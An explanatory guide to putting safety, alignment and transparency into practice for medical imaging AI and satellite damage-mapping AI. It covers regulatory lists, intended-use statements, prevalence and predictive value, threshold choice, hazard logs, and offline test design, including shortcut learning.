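# Putting safety, alignment and transparency into practice in medical imaging and satellite remote sensing AI

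## What is deployed, and what safety, alignment and transparency ask of it

Medical imaging AI is software that uses machine learning to process or interpret X-rays, CT and MRI scans and other images of the body. Satellite remote sensing AI works on images of the Earth's surface, for example to map damage after earthquakes, storms and wars. The two fields share much of their technology, mostly neural networks that learn from labelled images. In both, a model that scores well on its developer's images may do worse on new images from a hospital or a disaster area. The fields differ in regulation, in how people establish the correct answer, and in how much time people have to check the model's output.

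A recent medical example is DeepHealth's Chest XRay, which marks suspected abnormalities on chest X-rays. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has cleared it as computer-aided detection software (Imaging Technology News, *FDA Clears Chest X-ray Solution from DeepHealth*, 2026). DeepHealth built it on a foundation model, which is trained on broad data and then adapted to many tasks. A clinician still has to decide whether each marked abnormality is real.

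*HASTE* (2026) describes the HASTE platform for damage mapping, which grew out of work at Microsoft's AI for Good Research Lab. An analyst opens imagery taken after the disaster and draws a few labels on it. The platform trains a small model on those labels and maps the predicted level of damage to each building. Earlier models work well when the new event resembles past ones and clean images exist from before and after. In a real response, however, the "before" image may be years old or missing, the sensor and viewing angle change, and the damage may not resemble anything in the training set, so HASTE trains a new model each time.

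DeepHealth could test its model before any hospital used it, but a HASTE model does not exist before the disaster, so the most anyone can test in advance is the procedure that produces it.

For medicine, at least, the FDA keeps a public list of such systems. *The Current State Of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (Mesko, 2026) counted 1,614 devices on it in September 2026, of which 1,230, or 76%, belong to radiology. The latest decision on the list dates from 29 June, according to IntuitionLabs' *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026). Radiology's share has hardly changed since October 2023, when it was 531 of 691, or 77%. The FDA warns that the list is not comprehensive, because staff compile it mainly by looking for AI-related terms in public summaries.

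Many of these products process images without flagging anything. Carey reported in *Radiology drives July FDA AI-enabled medical device update* that of 211 devices the FDA added in July 2025, 58 fell under a single code for automated image processing. The FDA's list doesn't show how many hospitals use each product, though companies sometimes supply their own figures. Subtle Medical, which sells software that cleans up noisy scans, says its technology is on more than 1,300 scanners worldwide, according to Imaging Technology News' *Subtle Medical Gets FDA Clearance for CT Image Enhancement Software* (2026).

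Damage mapping has no licensing list from which to count deployed systems, and much of the operational work is still manual. *HASTE* notes that the European Union's Copernicus Emergency Management Service and the United Nations mapping service UNOSAT produce their maps by expert interpretation.

### Three terms and two sets of principles

Safety here means keeping the harm from a system's errors and misuse acceptably low in the setting where people use it. The setting matters because the same kind of error can have different consequences. A radiologist can dismiss a false alarm in ten seconds, but a false alarm in satellite imagery might send a relief team on a half-day drive. There is little direct evidence about harm and benefit in use. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, linked cleared devices to trial registries and publications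 and found 34 with a registered prospective trial. Only three had a study of outcomes such as death, illness or readmission. The search could have missed hospital studies that never named the product, but it would have to have missed a great many to change this conclusion.

Alignment here means the match between what developers built a system to optimise and what its users and the people affected need from it. (Elsewhere in AI research, it often refers to whether a very capable model pursues the goals its makers intended.) A chest X-ray model trained to agree with past radiology reports will also learn to repeat their oversights. A damage model trained to classify as many pixels as possible correctly may do well on warehouses and badly on small houses, although the relief agency wants to know how many families have lost their homes.

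Transparency means telling users, regulators and the public about a system's purpose, data, error rates and limits so that they can judge it. The FDA and the Canadian and British regulators jointly use a similar definition, based on whether appropriate information clearly reaches the relevant audiences. But the FDA's public summaries leave out most of the information that an application may contain, so a hospital choosing a product can know much less about it than the regulator did.

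The most widely agreed set of principles for medicine is FUTURE-AI, which Lekadir, Frangi and colleagues (2025) set out in *FUTURE-AI* after two years of voting and discussion among what became a group of 117 experts from 50 countries. Its name is an acronym of six principles:

- Fairness: the tool performs equally well across individuals and groups.
- Universality: it works outside the controlled environment where its developers built it.
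- Traceability: people can document and monitor it from development through to use.
- Usability: end users can reach a clinical goal with it efficiently and safely.
- Robustness: its accuracy holds up when the input data vary.
- Explainability: it provides clinically meaningful information about the logic behind its output.

The 30 recommendations are grouped under these six headings and a seventh, "general" one. Expectations are stricter for tools in clinical use than for research prototypes. Alignment does not appear by name, and the closest recommendation is to define the intended use and the users' requirements at the start.

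*Responsible AI for Earth Observation* (Ghamisi, Yu and colleagues, 2024) covers similar topics under the headings of unfair bias, security, privacy, ethical principles and social good. Its discussion of bias is the most practical part because it follows the order in which people build and use a model. It takes six types of bias from an earlier framework by Suresh and Guttag. The damage-mapping examples below are hypothetical.

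- Historical bias: the data record a past that no longer holds, as when a model trained on old storms meets much stronger ones.
- Representation bias: the sample leaves out part of the population, for instance because few labelled images show informal settlements.
- Measurement bias: a simple label stands in for a complex thing. If "damaged" means visible roof damage, a house with an intact roof over a crushed ground floor counts as sound.
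- Aggregation bias: one model covers groups that need separate ones, such as concrete towers and thatched houses.
- Evaluation bias: the test set or the score is unsuitable. Where 99% of buildings are standing, a model that never reports damage is 99% accurate.
- Deployment bias: someone misreads the output or applies it where it was never meant to go, as when an insurer rejects claims on the strength of a rapid relief map.

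Measurement and evaluation bias are alignment failures in the sense used here, because in both cases the developer is pursuing a number that does not match the need. Better documentation would do little to reduce either, but it might prevent some deployment bias if the insurer reads it.

### The four outcomes, and what prevalence does to a flag

Any system that answers yes or no about a case can be right in two ways and wrong in two ways. It can flag a true case (a true positive), flag a case where nothing is wrong (a false positive), pass over a true case (a false negative) or correctly leave a case alone (a true negative). Four standard measures follow from the counts:

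- Sensitivity, or recall, is the share of true cases that the system finds: TP / (TP + FN).
- Specificity is the share of true non-cases that it leaves unflagged: TN / (TN + FP).
- Positive predictive value, or precision, is the share of flags that are true: TP / (TP + FP).
- Negative predictive value is the share of unflagged cases that really are clear: TN / (TN + FN).

Remote sensing specialists use other words for two of these. Their "producer's accuracy" is sensitivity, and their "user's accuracy" is positive predictive value.

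Most systems compute a score and flag everything above a threshold. Lowering the threshold raises sensitivity but reduces specificity, so a developer can quote an impressive figure for either one alone.

Someone looking at a flag wants to know how likely it is to be correct, which depends on prevalence, the share of all cases that are actually positive. For example, a system with 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity might be run on 100,000 scans or buildings.

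| | Prevalence 0.5% | Prevalence 10% |
|---|---|---|
| True cases | 500 | 10,000 |
| Found | 450 | 9,000 |
| Missed | 50 | 1,000 |
| False alarms | 4,975 | 4,500 |
| All flags | 5,425 | 13,500 |
| Positive predictive value | 8% | 67% |

The model is identical in both columns. At the lower prevalence there are so many healthy cases that even 5% of them swamp the 450 real finds. In general, with sensitivity *Se*, specificity *Sp* and prevalence *p*,

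PPV = (*Se* × *p*) / (*Se* × *p* + (1 − *Sp*) × (1 − *p*)).

A flag from this system multiplies the odds of a true case by 18 (0.90 / 0.05), so odds of 1 to 199 become 18 to 199, and odds of 1 to 9 become 2 to 1. At a prevalence of 0.5% and the same sensitivity, specificity would have to rise from 95% to about 99.5% for half of all flags to be true.

So a precision figure from a specialist clinic, where many patients are ill, does not carry over to screening, and one from the centre of an earthquake zone does not carry over to its outskirts. Counting flags would also give nearly eleven times the true number of damaged buildings in the left-hand column, and about a third too many in the right-hand column. This is one reason Ghamisi and colleagues want area estimates to come from a checked reference sample rather than from counting pixels on the map.

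The table treats sensitivity and specificity as constant when a system moves to a new setting, but they often change. Distribution shift is a difference between the data a system was built on and the data it receives in use. A change in prevalence is a mild form that the formula can correct for. A new scanner, a different patient population or a low winter sun can alter the images themselves, and only fresh testing can then establish how much sensitivity and specificity have changed. Ghamisi and colleagues judge that methods for adapting satellite models to new conditions help only to a limited extent.

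### Turning a principle into a requirement

FUTURE-AI is deliberately general. During drafting, the experts discarded recommendations that drew heavy criticism, most of which prescribed specific methods. Whoever builds or buys a system therefore has to supply the measure, the limit and the data needed to test it against a principle such as fairness. *A Review of Methods for Trustworthy AI in Medical Imaging* (2026) collects candidate metrics for each FUTURE-AI recommendation.

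Lekadir and colleagues give a statistical parity difference between −0.1 and 0.1 as an example of a fairness criterion. The difference is the share of one group that the system flags minus the share it flags of another. This limit is testable but is a poor test for a system that detects a rare disease. At a prevalence of 0.5%, the system in the table flags 5.4% of everyone. A version that flagged 5.4% of men and no women would have a parity difference of 0.054 and would pass. A good system can also fail. If 20% of older patients and 0.5% of younger ones have the disease, a system that works equally well in both groups flags 22% of the older patients and 5.4% of the younger ones, which breaches the limit.

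In a detection task, patients benefit from having their disease found, so sensitivity is the better measure to compare. FUTURE-AI also includes it, under the name true positive rate, in its list of fairness metrics. A usable requirement might be that, on scans from at least two hospitals that contributed no data to development, the 95% confidence interval for the difference in sensitivity between women and men lies entirely between −10 and +10 percentage points.

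Testing a requirement written like that takes many confirmed cases. With 100 in each group and sensitivity near 90%, the margin of error on the difference is about 8 points either way, so even a perfectly fair system could easily fail. With 400 in each group, the margin falls to about 4 points. At a prevalence of 0.5%, finding 400 cases takes 80,000 scans per group, unless the testers add known cases to the test set.

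The same requirement would suit a damage map, with low-income and high-income neighbourhoods in place of women and men. Ghamisi and colleagues suggest this comparison for software that detects buildings. The test is harder to run here because the tester first needs another source to sort the neighbourhoods by income, which satellite images don't include.

### Who is responsible for what

For hospital AI, the division of labour is fairly clear on paper. The developer states the intended use (the task, population, equipment and users for which it has tested the system), reports the error rates, and supplies training and an interface that lets users overrule the output. The regulator decides whether the product may be sold for that use. The hospital checks that the system works on local patients and machines, and names the people who will supervise and audit it. The radiologist checks each result,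 overrules it where necessary and reports faults.

Lekadir and colleagues recommend explicitly dividing responsibility for AI-related errors among clinicians, health centres, developers and manufacturers, and compensating patients who are harmed. They concede that liability remains unsettled, including who should carry out the audits. Their consortium considered requiring third parties to run the clinical evaluations but dropped the idea as impractical at scale, especially where resources are scarce, which leaves much of the checking to organisations with a stake in the result.

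With a tool like HASTE, the roles are not separate even on paper. The analyst who draws the labels also trains the model and is its first user, so the same person can both mislabel the images and misread the resulting map. Usually no regulator has licensed the map. Ghamisi and colleagues describe a related case, the drone mapping of informal settlements in East Africa, where the lack of a coherent policy framework leaves much of the responsibility to industry self-regulation, which may not protect marginalised communities well enough.

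### Where the two fields part ways

A scan concerns one patient, and a false alarm for one person does not make up for a missed tumour in another. People often use a damage map to estimate totals for a district, where false alarms and missed buildings partly cancel. With the error rates used above, they cancel exactly when a third of the buildings are damaged. The total is then correct even though one flag in ten is wrong and the map misses one damaged building in ten. That may be good enough for deciding how many tents to send, but it is a bad basis for deciding which families get one.

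The fields also differ in their reference standard, the best available evidence of the truth, which is used to score the output. A biopsy can often confirm or rule out a suspected cancer, but doctors do not biopsy people whose scans look clear, so missed cases take longer to find. For damaged buildings the equivalent is a field survey, which is slow, sometimes dangerous and therefore rare. After a disaster, the survey may arrive too late to correct decisions already made. Ghamisi and colleagues list sufficient independent evaluation data among the hardest things to obtain in Earth observation generally.

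Unlike patients who come in for a scan, people in areas imaged by satellite have usually not agreed to be imaged. A map that labels a neighbourhood a slum can expose its residents to exclusion or eviction, even when the label is correct. One common protection is to publish coarser maps, for example in cells of 100 by 100 metres, but this also removes the building-by-building detail that makes a damage map useful to a rescue team.

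## Deciding what the system is for and what could go wrong

How a rescue team will use a map determines whether it needs to show individual buildings or only 100-metre cells. What a medical scan tool needs to show also depends on its use. Developers describe that use in an intended-use statement (British regulators usually say "intended purpose"), which guides the people who later test, approve and monitor the system.

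### Writing the intended-use statement

Besides the task, population, equipment and users, the statement has to fix the action that follows an output. The International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), where regulators from different countries agree on common guidance, offers a fill-in template in IMDRF's *Characterization Considerations for Medical Device Software and Software-Specific Risk* (2025). It also has a blank for contraindications, the cases in which nobody should use the tool. Equipment has no blank of its own and has to go in with the inputs. For an imaginary head-CT tool, the result might read:

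> This software analyses CT head scans of adults with suspected bleeding inside the skull and moves those that appear to show a bleed to the top of the reporting list. It takes scans without contrast dye from scanner models A and B. It is contraindicated for patients under 18. Radiologists use it in hospitals with an emergency department, and they still read every scan and make the diagnosis.

A damage map could carry a similar statement:

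> This map estimates which buildings the earthquake destroyed inside the outlined area, from satellite images with 50-centimetre pixels taken the following day. Search coordinators use it to choose which streets to visit first. It does not cover buildings under cloud. Nobody should use it to declare a building safe or to settle a compensation claim.

A statement of intended purpose can easily leave out what the user does with the system's output. In *Crafting an intended purpose in the context of software* (2023), the MHRA, Britain's medical device regulator, rewrites a vague statement about an eye-scan tool for "patients with diabetes". The new version specifies trained optometrists, adults aged 40 to 70 with type 2 diabetes, stage 1 eye disease, particular scanners, and a minimum sensitivity of 97% and specificity of 88%. It still omits what the optometrist does after a flag, which the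 same guidance lists as a fault. If every flag leads to a hospital referral, up to 12% of the people without the disease will go to hospital unnecessarily, though many of them may not have to go if the optometrist looks again first.

The action also determines how much harm a miss can do. When software moves suspected bleeds up a list, the bleeds it misses wait longer. If a hospital used the same software to take normal-looking scans off the list, nobody would read the scans with missed bleeds. IMDRF therefore treats otherwise identical products as different devices when their contexts of use differ.

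Developers may want to keep the wording broad so they can sell to more hospitals, but they then need more evidence. If a manufacturer does not state the population, the MHRA assumes the largest one possible and expects evidence for all of it. One of its examples is a tool to help general practitioners (GPs) look for gall bladder cancer on ultrasound in adults aged 18 to 70. The test data came from one specialist centre with one type of machine, more than 80% of the patients were women, and nobody was younger than 43. The developer also hadn't assessed whether GPs could use the tool. The manufacturer has to narrow the age range to 45 to 75 and run a study with GPs, which delays approval by two years.

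### A child's scan and an adult tool

The MHRA also expects manufacturers to document reasonably foreseeable misuse, and a hospital that treats both adults and children may well run an adult tool on a child. The UK's Royal College of Radiologists describes such a case in *Post-deployment monitoring and safety reporting of AI medical imaging devices* (2026). The college calls the case hypothetical in one place and an anonymised clinical example in another, so it illustrates how such a failure can happen but not how often it does.

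A busy emergency department had installed a tool that moved abnormal head CTs to the top of the on-call radiologist's list. A child with a brain haemorrhage was scanned there. The tool was not approved for children and did not prioritise the scan, which was in the same list as the adults' scans. The radiographer who scanned the child noticed the abnormality but didn't alert anyone, assuming the tool would. The radiologist found the haemorrhage several hours later.

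The harm in this story could have occurred even if the software was accurate. A missing flag could mean "no bleed found" or "not assessed", and the staff did not know the tool's limits well enough to tell which. The tool had also weakened an older safeguard, because without the tool the radiographer would presumably have made a phone call.

The department kept the tool for adults and changed its reporting system so that every child's head CT goes to the top of the list. This is better than reminding staff, because it works even when they are busy and forget. It puts healthy children ahead of some seriously ill adults, which is tolerable as long as the department scans few children.

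Hospitals can't always look up whether a tool suits children. Kelly and colleagues (2025), whose study the Royal College of Radiologists cites, found that this was unclear for 41% of devices. The college therefore tells hospitals to get the supplier to confirm in writing which patients and uses it has trained and validated the model for. Even a label that mentions children is weak evidence that a tool suits them. *Performance of adult-trained artificial intelligence models in paediatric imaging* (Laborie, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports that only 28 of 149 US devices labelled for use in children had validation data that included children. For 99 of the 149, there was no information on whether the data included children.

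The same review collected 20 studies that ran adult models on children's images without adapting them, and performance fell in all but two. For lung nodules, sensitivity was 68–100% in adults and 26–68% in children. Performance was worst for children aged two and under. Some of the studies shared patients and many used data from a single hospital, so the size of the drop is uncertain, but the direction is fairly clear. False alarms can increase too. *Lack of children in public medical imaging data* reports an experiment with models trained to detect enlarged hearts on adult X-rays. Among healthy children under 11, the models wrongly flagged more of the younger ones. Matching the contrast of the images did not solve the problem.

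### Choosing the target

A model can have a sound intended-use statement and still learn to predict something other than what the statement describes. Training needs a label for every example, and the outcome people care about is often expensive to measure, so developers use a label that is already in the database. Alignment depends heavily on the choice of label.

The best-known example comes from outside imaging. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer et al., 2019) examined software that helped US health systems choose patients for extra care. The software predicted how much each patient would cost, on the assumption that sicker people cost more. But the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally sick white patients, so Black patients had to be sicker to get the same score. Correcting this would have raised the share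 of Black patients among those the software picked automatically from 17.7% to 46.5%. The software predicted costs about equally well for both groups, so testing it against its own label, cost, would have found little wrong. When the researchers replaced that label with a combination of predicted cost and predicted health, the bias fell by 84%.

Pierson and colleagues (2021) found a similar problem in X-rays of arthritic knees. Radiologists usually grade these on a standard severity scale, but Black patients report more pain than white patients with the same grade. The researchers trained a model to predict patients' reported pain rather than the grade. The standard grade accounted for 9% of the racial gap in pain and the model's score for 43%, so the images contained relevant information that the grade left out. Pain is also an imperfect target because it depends on much besides the knee,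 and the result does not establish that surgery would help the patients whom the new score ranks higher.

Later work on damage maps has run into the same difficulty. *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (Cioppa, Blua and colleagues, 2026) points out that human analysts at Copernicus, the EU's mapping service, may mark a building "possibly damaged" because there is debris nearby or a neighbouring building is damaged. A model trained on such labels will partly learn to recognise damaged neighbourhoods. Melamed and colleagues (2022) designed a test for this by pasting single damaged buildings into images of undamaged surroundings. A model that no longer detects the damage was probably relying on the surroundings.

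Developers can check a convenient label against a small sample of a measure closer to what users need to know, such as biopsy results or a field survey, and see whether the two differ more for some groups than for others. This check is also worthwhile for report-writing models trained on clinicians' preferences, since clinicians may like a report that is wrong.

### What counts as damage

With satellite images, developers also have to choose which unit to label. Cioppa and colleagues find that researchers use the term "building damage assessment" for several tasks, sometimes within the same paper.

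The simplest version cuts the image into rectangular crops and classifies each by whether it contains a damaged building. Labelling the crops takes little work, and the results may be enough to show an analyst where to look first. However, a negative result could mean that the buildings are intact, that there are no buildings or that the crop shows only part of a building, and a coordinator planning access to the area needs to know which.

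Pixel-level models assign every pixel to a class such as background, intact building or destroyed building. They locate damage precisely and can estimate how much roof area is affected. They can't count buildings without further processing, because adjoining houses of the same class merge into one patch.

A building-level map gives each building its own outline or box and a damage label. This suits an inspection list or a count of lost homes, but someone has to find the buildings first. Volunteer-made maps such as OpenStreetMap supply many of the outlines, though in places they are incomplete or out of date. Some projects train a model on pixels and then combine its results within each outline, so the model is trained for pixel accuracy even though its users read the map building by building.

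The choice of unit can change the headline figure. Suppose a district has one intact warehouse of 5,000 square metres and 50 houses of 60 square metres each, and an earthquake destroys 40 of the houses. At the pixel level, 30% of the built area is destroyed (2,400 of 8,000 square metres). At the building level, the figure is 78% (40 of 51 buildings). If the whole district fits in one image crop, 100% of crops contain damage. All three figures are correct, but an agency ordering tents needs to know how many houses were destroyed.

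Damage classes also vary. In xBD, a widely used collection of labelled disaster images, a building surrounded by water counts as damaged even if nothing else is visibly wrong. That definition makes sense for a map of households affected by a flood, but much less for a map of buildings at risk of collapse. Copernicus has a "possibly damaged" class, whereas Chen and colleagues (2025), who built the BRIGHT dataset, suggest counting possibly damaged buildings as intact, which lowers the number of buildings labelled as damaged.

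Cioppa and colleagues argue for building-level definitions that work with any sensor and do not require an image from before the disaster. That seems right for most relief work, where people usually act on buildings and households. Building-level definitions would be excessive for a first look at a large region, when the only question is which towns to photograph in more detail.

### How bad is a miss?

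Once the target is settled, someone has to choose the threshold. Let *p* be the probability that a case is a true one, C_FP the cost of a false alarm and C_FN the cost of a miss, both measured against the correct decision. Flagging the case has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × C_FP, because the flag is a mistake only if the case is clear. Leaving it unflagged has an expected cost of *p* × C_FN. Flagging is therefore cheaper when

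(1 − *p*) × C_FP < *p* × C_FN,

which rearranges to

*p* > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN).

The threshold depends only on how bad a miss is relative to a false alarm. If a miss is 20 times as bad, the threshold is 1/21, or about 4.8%. A borderline flag is then wrong about 20 times out of 21 but still worth raising. If the two errors are equally bad, the threshold is 50%.

The rule can also show when a tool is not worth using. At a prevalence of 0.5%, the system in the first section's table, with 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity, produced flags that were right 8.3% of the time. With a ratio of 20, this is well above the 4.8% threshold, so acting on the flags is worthwhile. With a ratio of 10, the threshold rises to 9.1%, and ignoring every flag would be better. If a false alarm counts as one unit of harm and a miss as ten, the 4,975 false alarms and 50 misses add up to 5,475 units, while missing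 all 500 true cases would add up to 5,000.

This works only if the model's scores are calibrated, meaning that about 5% of the cases it scores at 5% turn out to be positive. The derivation also assumes that each flag adds the same burden however many there are, which is false for a queue. A radiologist might defend treating a missed bleed as 500 times as bad as a false alarm, because a false alarm takes a minute and a missed bleed can kill. The threshold would then be about 0.2%. If most scans scored above that, they would all be marked urgent, and the real bleeds would wait about as long as before.

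Patients may weigh the errors differently. In cancer screening, a false alarm that takes the radiologist a few minutes may mean weeks of worry and a biopsy for the patient. Some patients would accept many false alarms to avoid one missed cancer, and others would not.

A relief agency may need more than one ratio for the same map. During a search for survivors, a miss can leave people under rubble, but a false alarm uses up hours the team could spend digging elsewhere. The agency might decide that a miss is 20 times as bad as a false alarm. Weeks later, when it uses the map to hand out repair grants, a family that the map missed can appeal, so the agency might consider a miss only three times as bad as a wasted grant, which would put the threshold at 25%. Publishing the probabilities instead of a yes-or-no map would let each user apply their own threshold.

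How much worse a miss is than a false alarm, expressed as a ratio, is a value judgement that imagery cannot settle. The Royal College of Radiologists' *AI deployment fundamentals for medical imaging* (2024) recommends that hospitals discuss what performance is acceptable in their own setting and consider, before any errors occur, how false positives and false negatives would affect patients and the service. A hospital that keeps the supplier's default threshold also accepts the ratio it implies, which is (1 − *t*)/*t* for a threshold *t* on a calibrated score. A default of 10% treats a miss as nine times as bad as a false alarm. Developers could include the ratio in the intended-use statement and name the people who chose it, so that patients or residents who disagree have something specific to challenge.

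### Hazard logs and safety cases

Many failures, including the delayed scan of the child, have nothing to do with the threshold. A hazard log is a table in which a team records each way the system could contribute to harm, how serious and likely the harm is, and what the team has done about it. A clinical safety case is the argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated place.

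In England, the manufacturer follows the standard DCB0129 and the hospital follows a companion standard, DCB0160. Both require a hazard log and a safety report, and the Health and Social Care Act 2012 gives the duty legal force. The hospital needs its own log because the manufacturer can't know, for example, that the hospital puts adults and children on the same reporting list. The Royal College of Radiologists wants the log tailored to the tool's purpose, with entries for overcalling as well as for missed abnormalities.

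ISO 14971, the international standard for managing the risks of medical devices, is the usual basis for rating hazards. It treats risk as a combination of the probability of harm and its severity. Experts have no agreed way to estimate how often software will fail, so IMDRF suggests assuming that the failure happens and estimating how likely it is to lead to harm. Suppose a hospital scans 1,000 children's heads a year, 3% of them have a bleed, and radiographers fail to raise the alarm in one case out of five. If the tool never flags a child, six children with bleeds will wait in the queue each year. Moving all 1,000 scans to the top of the queue would mean about three priority scans a day, which is a modest burden.

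The table below shows one invented log entry for each field, using those figures for the scan tool.

| | Head-CT triage tool | Damage map |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | A child's scan with a bleed gets no flag | Destroyed homes are missing from the map |
| Cause | The tool covers only adults, but all scans share one list | The building outlines predate a new settlement |
| Route to harm | Staff assume that an unflagged scan can wait | Coordinators assume that a blank area is undamaged and send teams elsewhere |
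| Severity | Catastrophic: death or lasting brain damage | Catastrophic: trapped people die |
| Likelihood before controls | About six delayed bleeds a year | High in fast-growing towns |
| Controls | The list puts every child first; radiographers phone through any bleed they see | Analysts check the outlines against the new image and shade gaps "not assessed"; coordinators call local staff about them |
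| Remaining risk | Low, but a wrong date of birth defeats the rule | Medium, because cloud can hide a settlement |
| Evidence to collect | Time from scan to report for every child | Share of a sample of visible buildings that have an outline |
| Owner | Lead emergency radiologist | Head of the mapping team |

In both entries, people mistake the absence of a result for good news. A line in the manual would be a weak safeguard against this. The MHRA's *Insights from the AI Airlock Phase 2 Simulation Workshop* reports that participants in a February 2026 workshop on intended purpose considered disclaimers insufficient on their own and wanted manufacturers to build in technical barriers. They discussed only products based on language models, but the argument applies here too. For example, a scan tool could read the patient's age from the image file and display "not assessed" for a child.

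The safety case then has to connect the hazard log to a claim. For the scan tool, the claim might be that using it to prioritise adults' head CTs in this hospital is acceptably safe. Telling staff about children would be poor support for that claim. Much better support would be a test in which 50 dummy scans labelled as children's all reached the top of the list, along with records of how long real children's scans waited. The Royal College of Radiologists suggests asking suppliers for their safety case report or a summary of their hazard log, which gives the hospital a starting point.

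DCB0160 doesn't apply to relief agencies, but an agency can keep the same kind of log. The agency would have to write most of the log before any disaster, leaving blanks for the date of the building outlines, the cloud cover and the area left unassessed. The analyst would fill these in before releasing the map.

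## Testing a medical imaging model before it reaches patients

In an offline test, testers run a model on stored scans that doctors have already assessed to establish the correct answer. This puts no patient at risk and is usually the first check on whether the model performs as described in its intended-use statement. Several easily made mistakes in the set-up make a model look better than it is.

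### Splitting the data

Developers divide their scans into three sets. The model learns from the training set, and the developers compare versions and settings on the tuning set. They keep the test set for the end, to estimate how well the model will do on new cases.

A developer has to split the data into training and test sets by patient rather than by image. A widely used public collection of chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) holds 112,120 images of 30,805 patients, an average of about 3.6 each. If a developer randomly puts 80% of the images in the training set and the rest in the test set, then for a test image from a patient with four X-rays, there is a 99% chance that at least one of the patient's other X-rays is in the training set. The model can then score well by recognising that patient's ribcage or pacemaker, which doesn't help with new patients.

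Even when developers split the data by patient, the training and test images come from the same scanners, staff and referral patterns. To estimate how the model will do elsewhere, developers also have to hold back all the images from some hospitals. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) split the patients of two hospital systems into 70% for training, 10% for tuning and 20% for testing, and used a third system's X-rays only for testing.

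### Choosing the truth

The easiest reference standard to obtain is the old radiology report, from which software can extract labels for thousands of images. The NIH collection got its labels this way. These labels contain both the radiologists' mistakes and the software's. In *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*, Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026) inspected images from two public collections. They found a plain grey rectangle in one and a skull X-ray labelled with lung diseases in the other.

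A panel of radiologists can relabel the images, including the healthy ones. But if they all miss a tumour, they will label that image tumour-free, and finding the tumour will count as a false positive for the model.

A biopsy is firmer evidence, but the patients who have one are not typical. Antic, Deppen and colleagues (2025) compared eight models in *Performance of lung cancer prediction models*. Some did fairly well on lung nodules found by chance, but all eight did poorly on biopsied nodules, probably because doctors tend to biopsy the nodules they can't judge from the scan.

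The Royal College of Radiologists accepts long follow-up without adverse consequences as confirmation that a scan was clear. Follow-up is slow, though, and a cancer that appears a year later may not have existed on the day of the scan.

Testers can also use a better scan as the reference. *Diagnostic Performance of Different AI Tools for Chest Radiography* paired 1,707 chest X-rays with CT scans taken within 14 days. Only 55.4% of the abnormalities that radiologists confirmed on CT were visible on the X-ray, and the study measured sensitivity only on those. A tool that found 90% of the visible abnormalities and none of the others would have found about half of all the abnormalities confirmed on CT. Both figures are valid, but a patient who hears "90%" will probably assume it covers all abnormalities.

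*Commercial AI Varies in Lung Cancer Detection* shows how much the choice of product can matter. In Sheffield, England, Maiter and colleagues ran seven commercial products on 5,235 chest X-rays of adults referred by general practitioners for any reason. Radiologists had reported a tumour in 2.2% of the X-rays. The hospital's cancer team confirmed lung cancer in 1.6%, and in 1.4% the tumour was visible in hindsight.

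The study compared the products by AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the chance that a model gives a random patient with the disease a higher score than a random patient without it, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The products' AUCs ranged from 0.80 to 0.94 when scored against visible, confirmed cancers, and 9 of 15 pairs differed significantly. The range narrowed to 0.81 to 0.88 when the radiologists' reports were used instead, and only 4 pairs differed significantly. A hospital that tested the products against its own radiologists' reports would have had trouble telling good products from mediocre ones.

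The patients without the disease need to be chosen for the test set as carefully as those with it. The Royal College of Radiologists wants them to represent the people doctors refer, many of whom have other conditions that resemble the disease. In Sheffield, other abnormalities accounted for a median of 71% of the products' false alarms. Most of these would not have appeared in a test set of only cancers and healthy lungs.

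### Fixing the threshold and counting the cases

The AUC summarises performance across all possible thresholds, but a hospital has to use one. Testers should choose it on the tuning data and record it before they open the test set, because otherwise they could fit it to the test answers. Zech and colleagues set theirs separately on each test set to reach 95% sensitivity. That is reasonable for comparing models in research, but a hospital can't do it with patients whose diagnoses it doesn't yet know.

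Fixed thresholds can behave differently at a new hospital. The review *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology* found that models lost up to 24% of their specificity on outside data, while sensitivity stayed above 85% in most external tests. We would expect this pattern if the new hospital's images raised all the scores slightly and the threshold stayed the same, although there may be other causes.

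How precise the result is depends on the number of true cases, which can be small even in a large test set. For a sensitivity *p* measured on *n* patients with the disease, the 95% margin of error is roughly

1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*).

The Sheffield test set had 5,235 patients but only 72 visible cancers. The most sensitive product found 56 of them, or 78%, with a margin of error of about 10 percentage points. The least sensitive found 15, or 21%, with a margin of 9 points. Because that gap is so large, 72 cancers are enough to tell the two products apart, but they are too few to reliably distinguish a product with 75% sensitivity from one with 80%.

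To measure a sensitivity of around 80% to within 5 points, testers need about 246 cancers. At Sheffield's rate, that means nearly 18,000 X-rays, or more than two years of referrals. The Royal College of Radiologists describes a quicker design, in which testers measure sensitivity on a group of known cancer patients and specificity on a separate group without cancer. They then have to calculate the positive predictive value using the real prevalence, because the proportion of cancer patients in the test set is artificial.

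A model can also seem to work well at new hospitals because the test included too few cases to detect a drop in performance. One of Zech and colleagues' models had an AUC of 0.750 on new patients from the NIH, where it was trained, and 0.725 at the outside hospitals in Indiana. The difference was not significant, but Indiana had only 39 pneumonia cases, and the 95% confidence interval for its AUC ran from 0.644 to 0.807. Performance there could have been as good as at the NIH or seriously worse.

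### Shortcuts

A model can pass a well-run test at the hospital that supplied its training data by relying on a cue that happens to accompany the disease there, such as a scanner's marking or a particular kind of bed. This is called shortcut learning, and the model fails where the cue and the disease no longer occur together.

The pneumonia study by Zech and colleagues is the classic demonstration that a model can perform well on new patients from the hospitals that supplied its training data but worse on patients elsewhere. The training data came from the NIH and Mount Sinai, a New York hospital system. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai X-rays and 1.2% of the NIH ones, so about 91% of the pneumonia images came from Mount Sinai and about 80% of the others came from the NIH. Ranking images by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861, and a separate model identified the hospital from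 the image more than 99.9% of the time. The pneumonia model trained on both sources had an AUC of 0.931 on new patients from the same two places and 0.815 on patients in Indiana.

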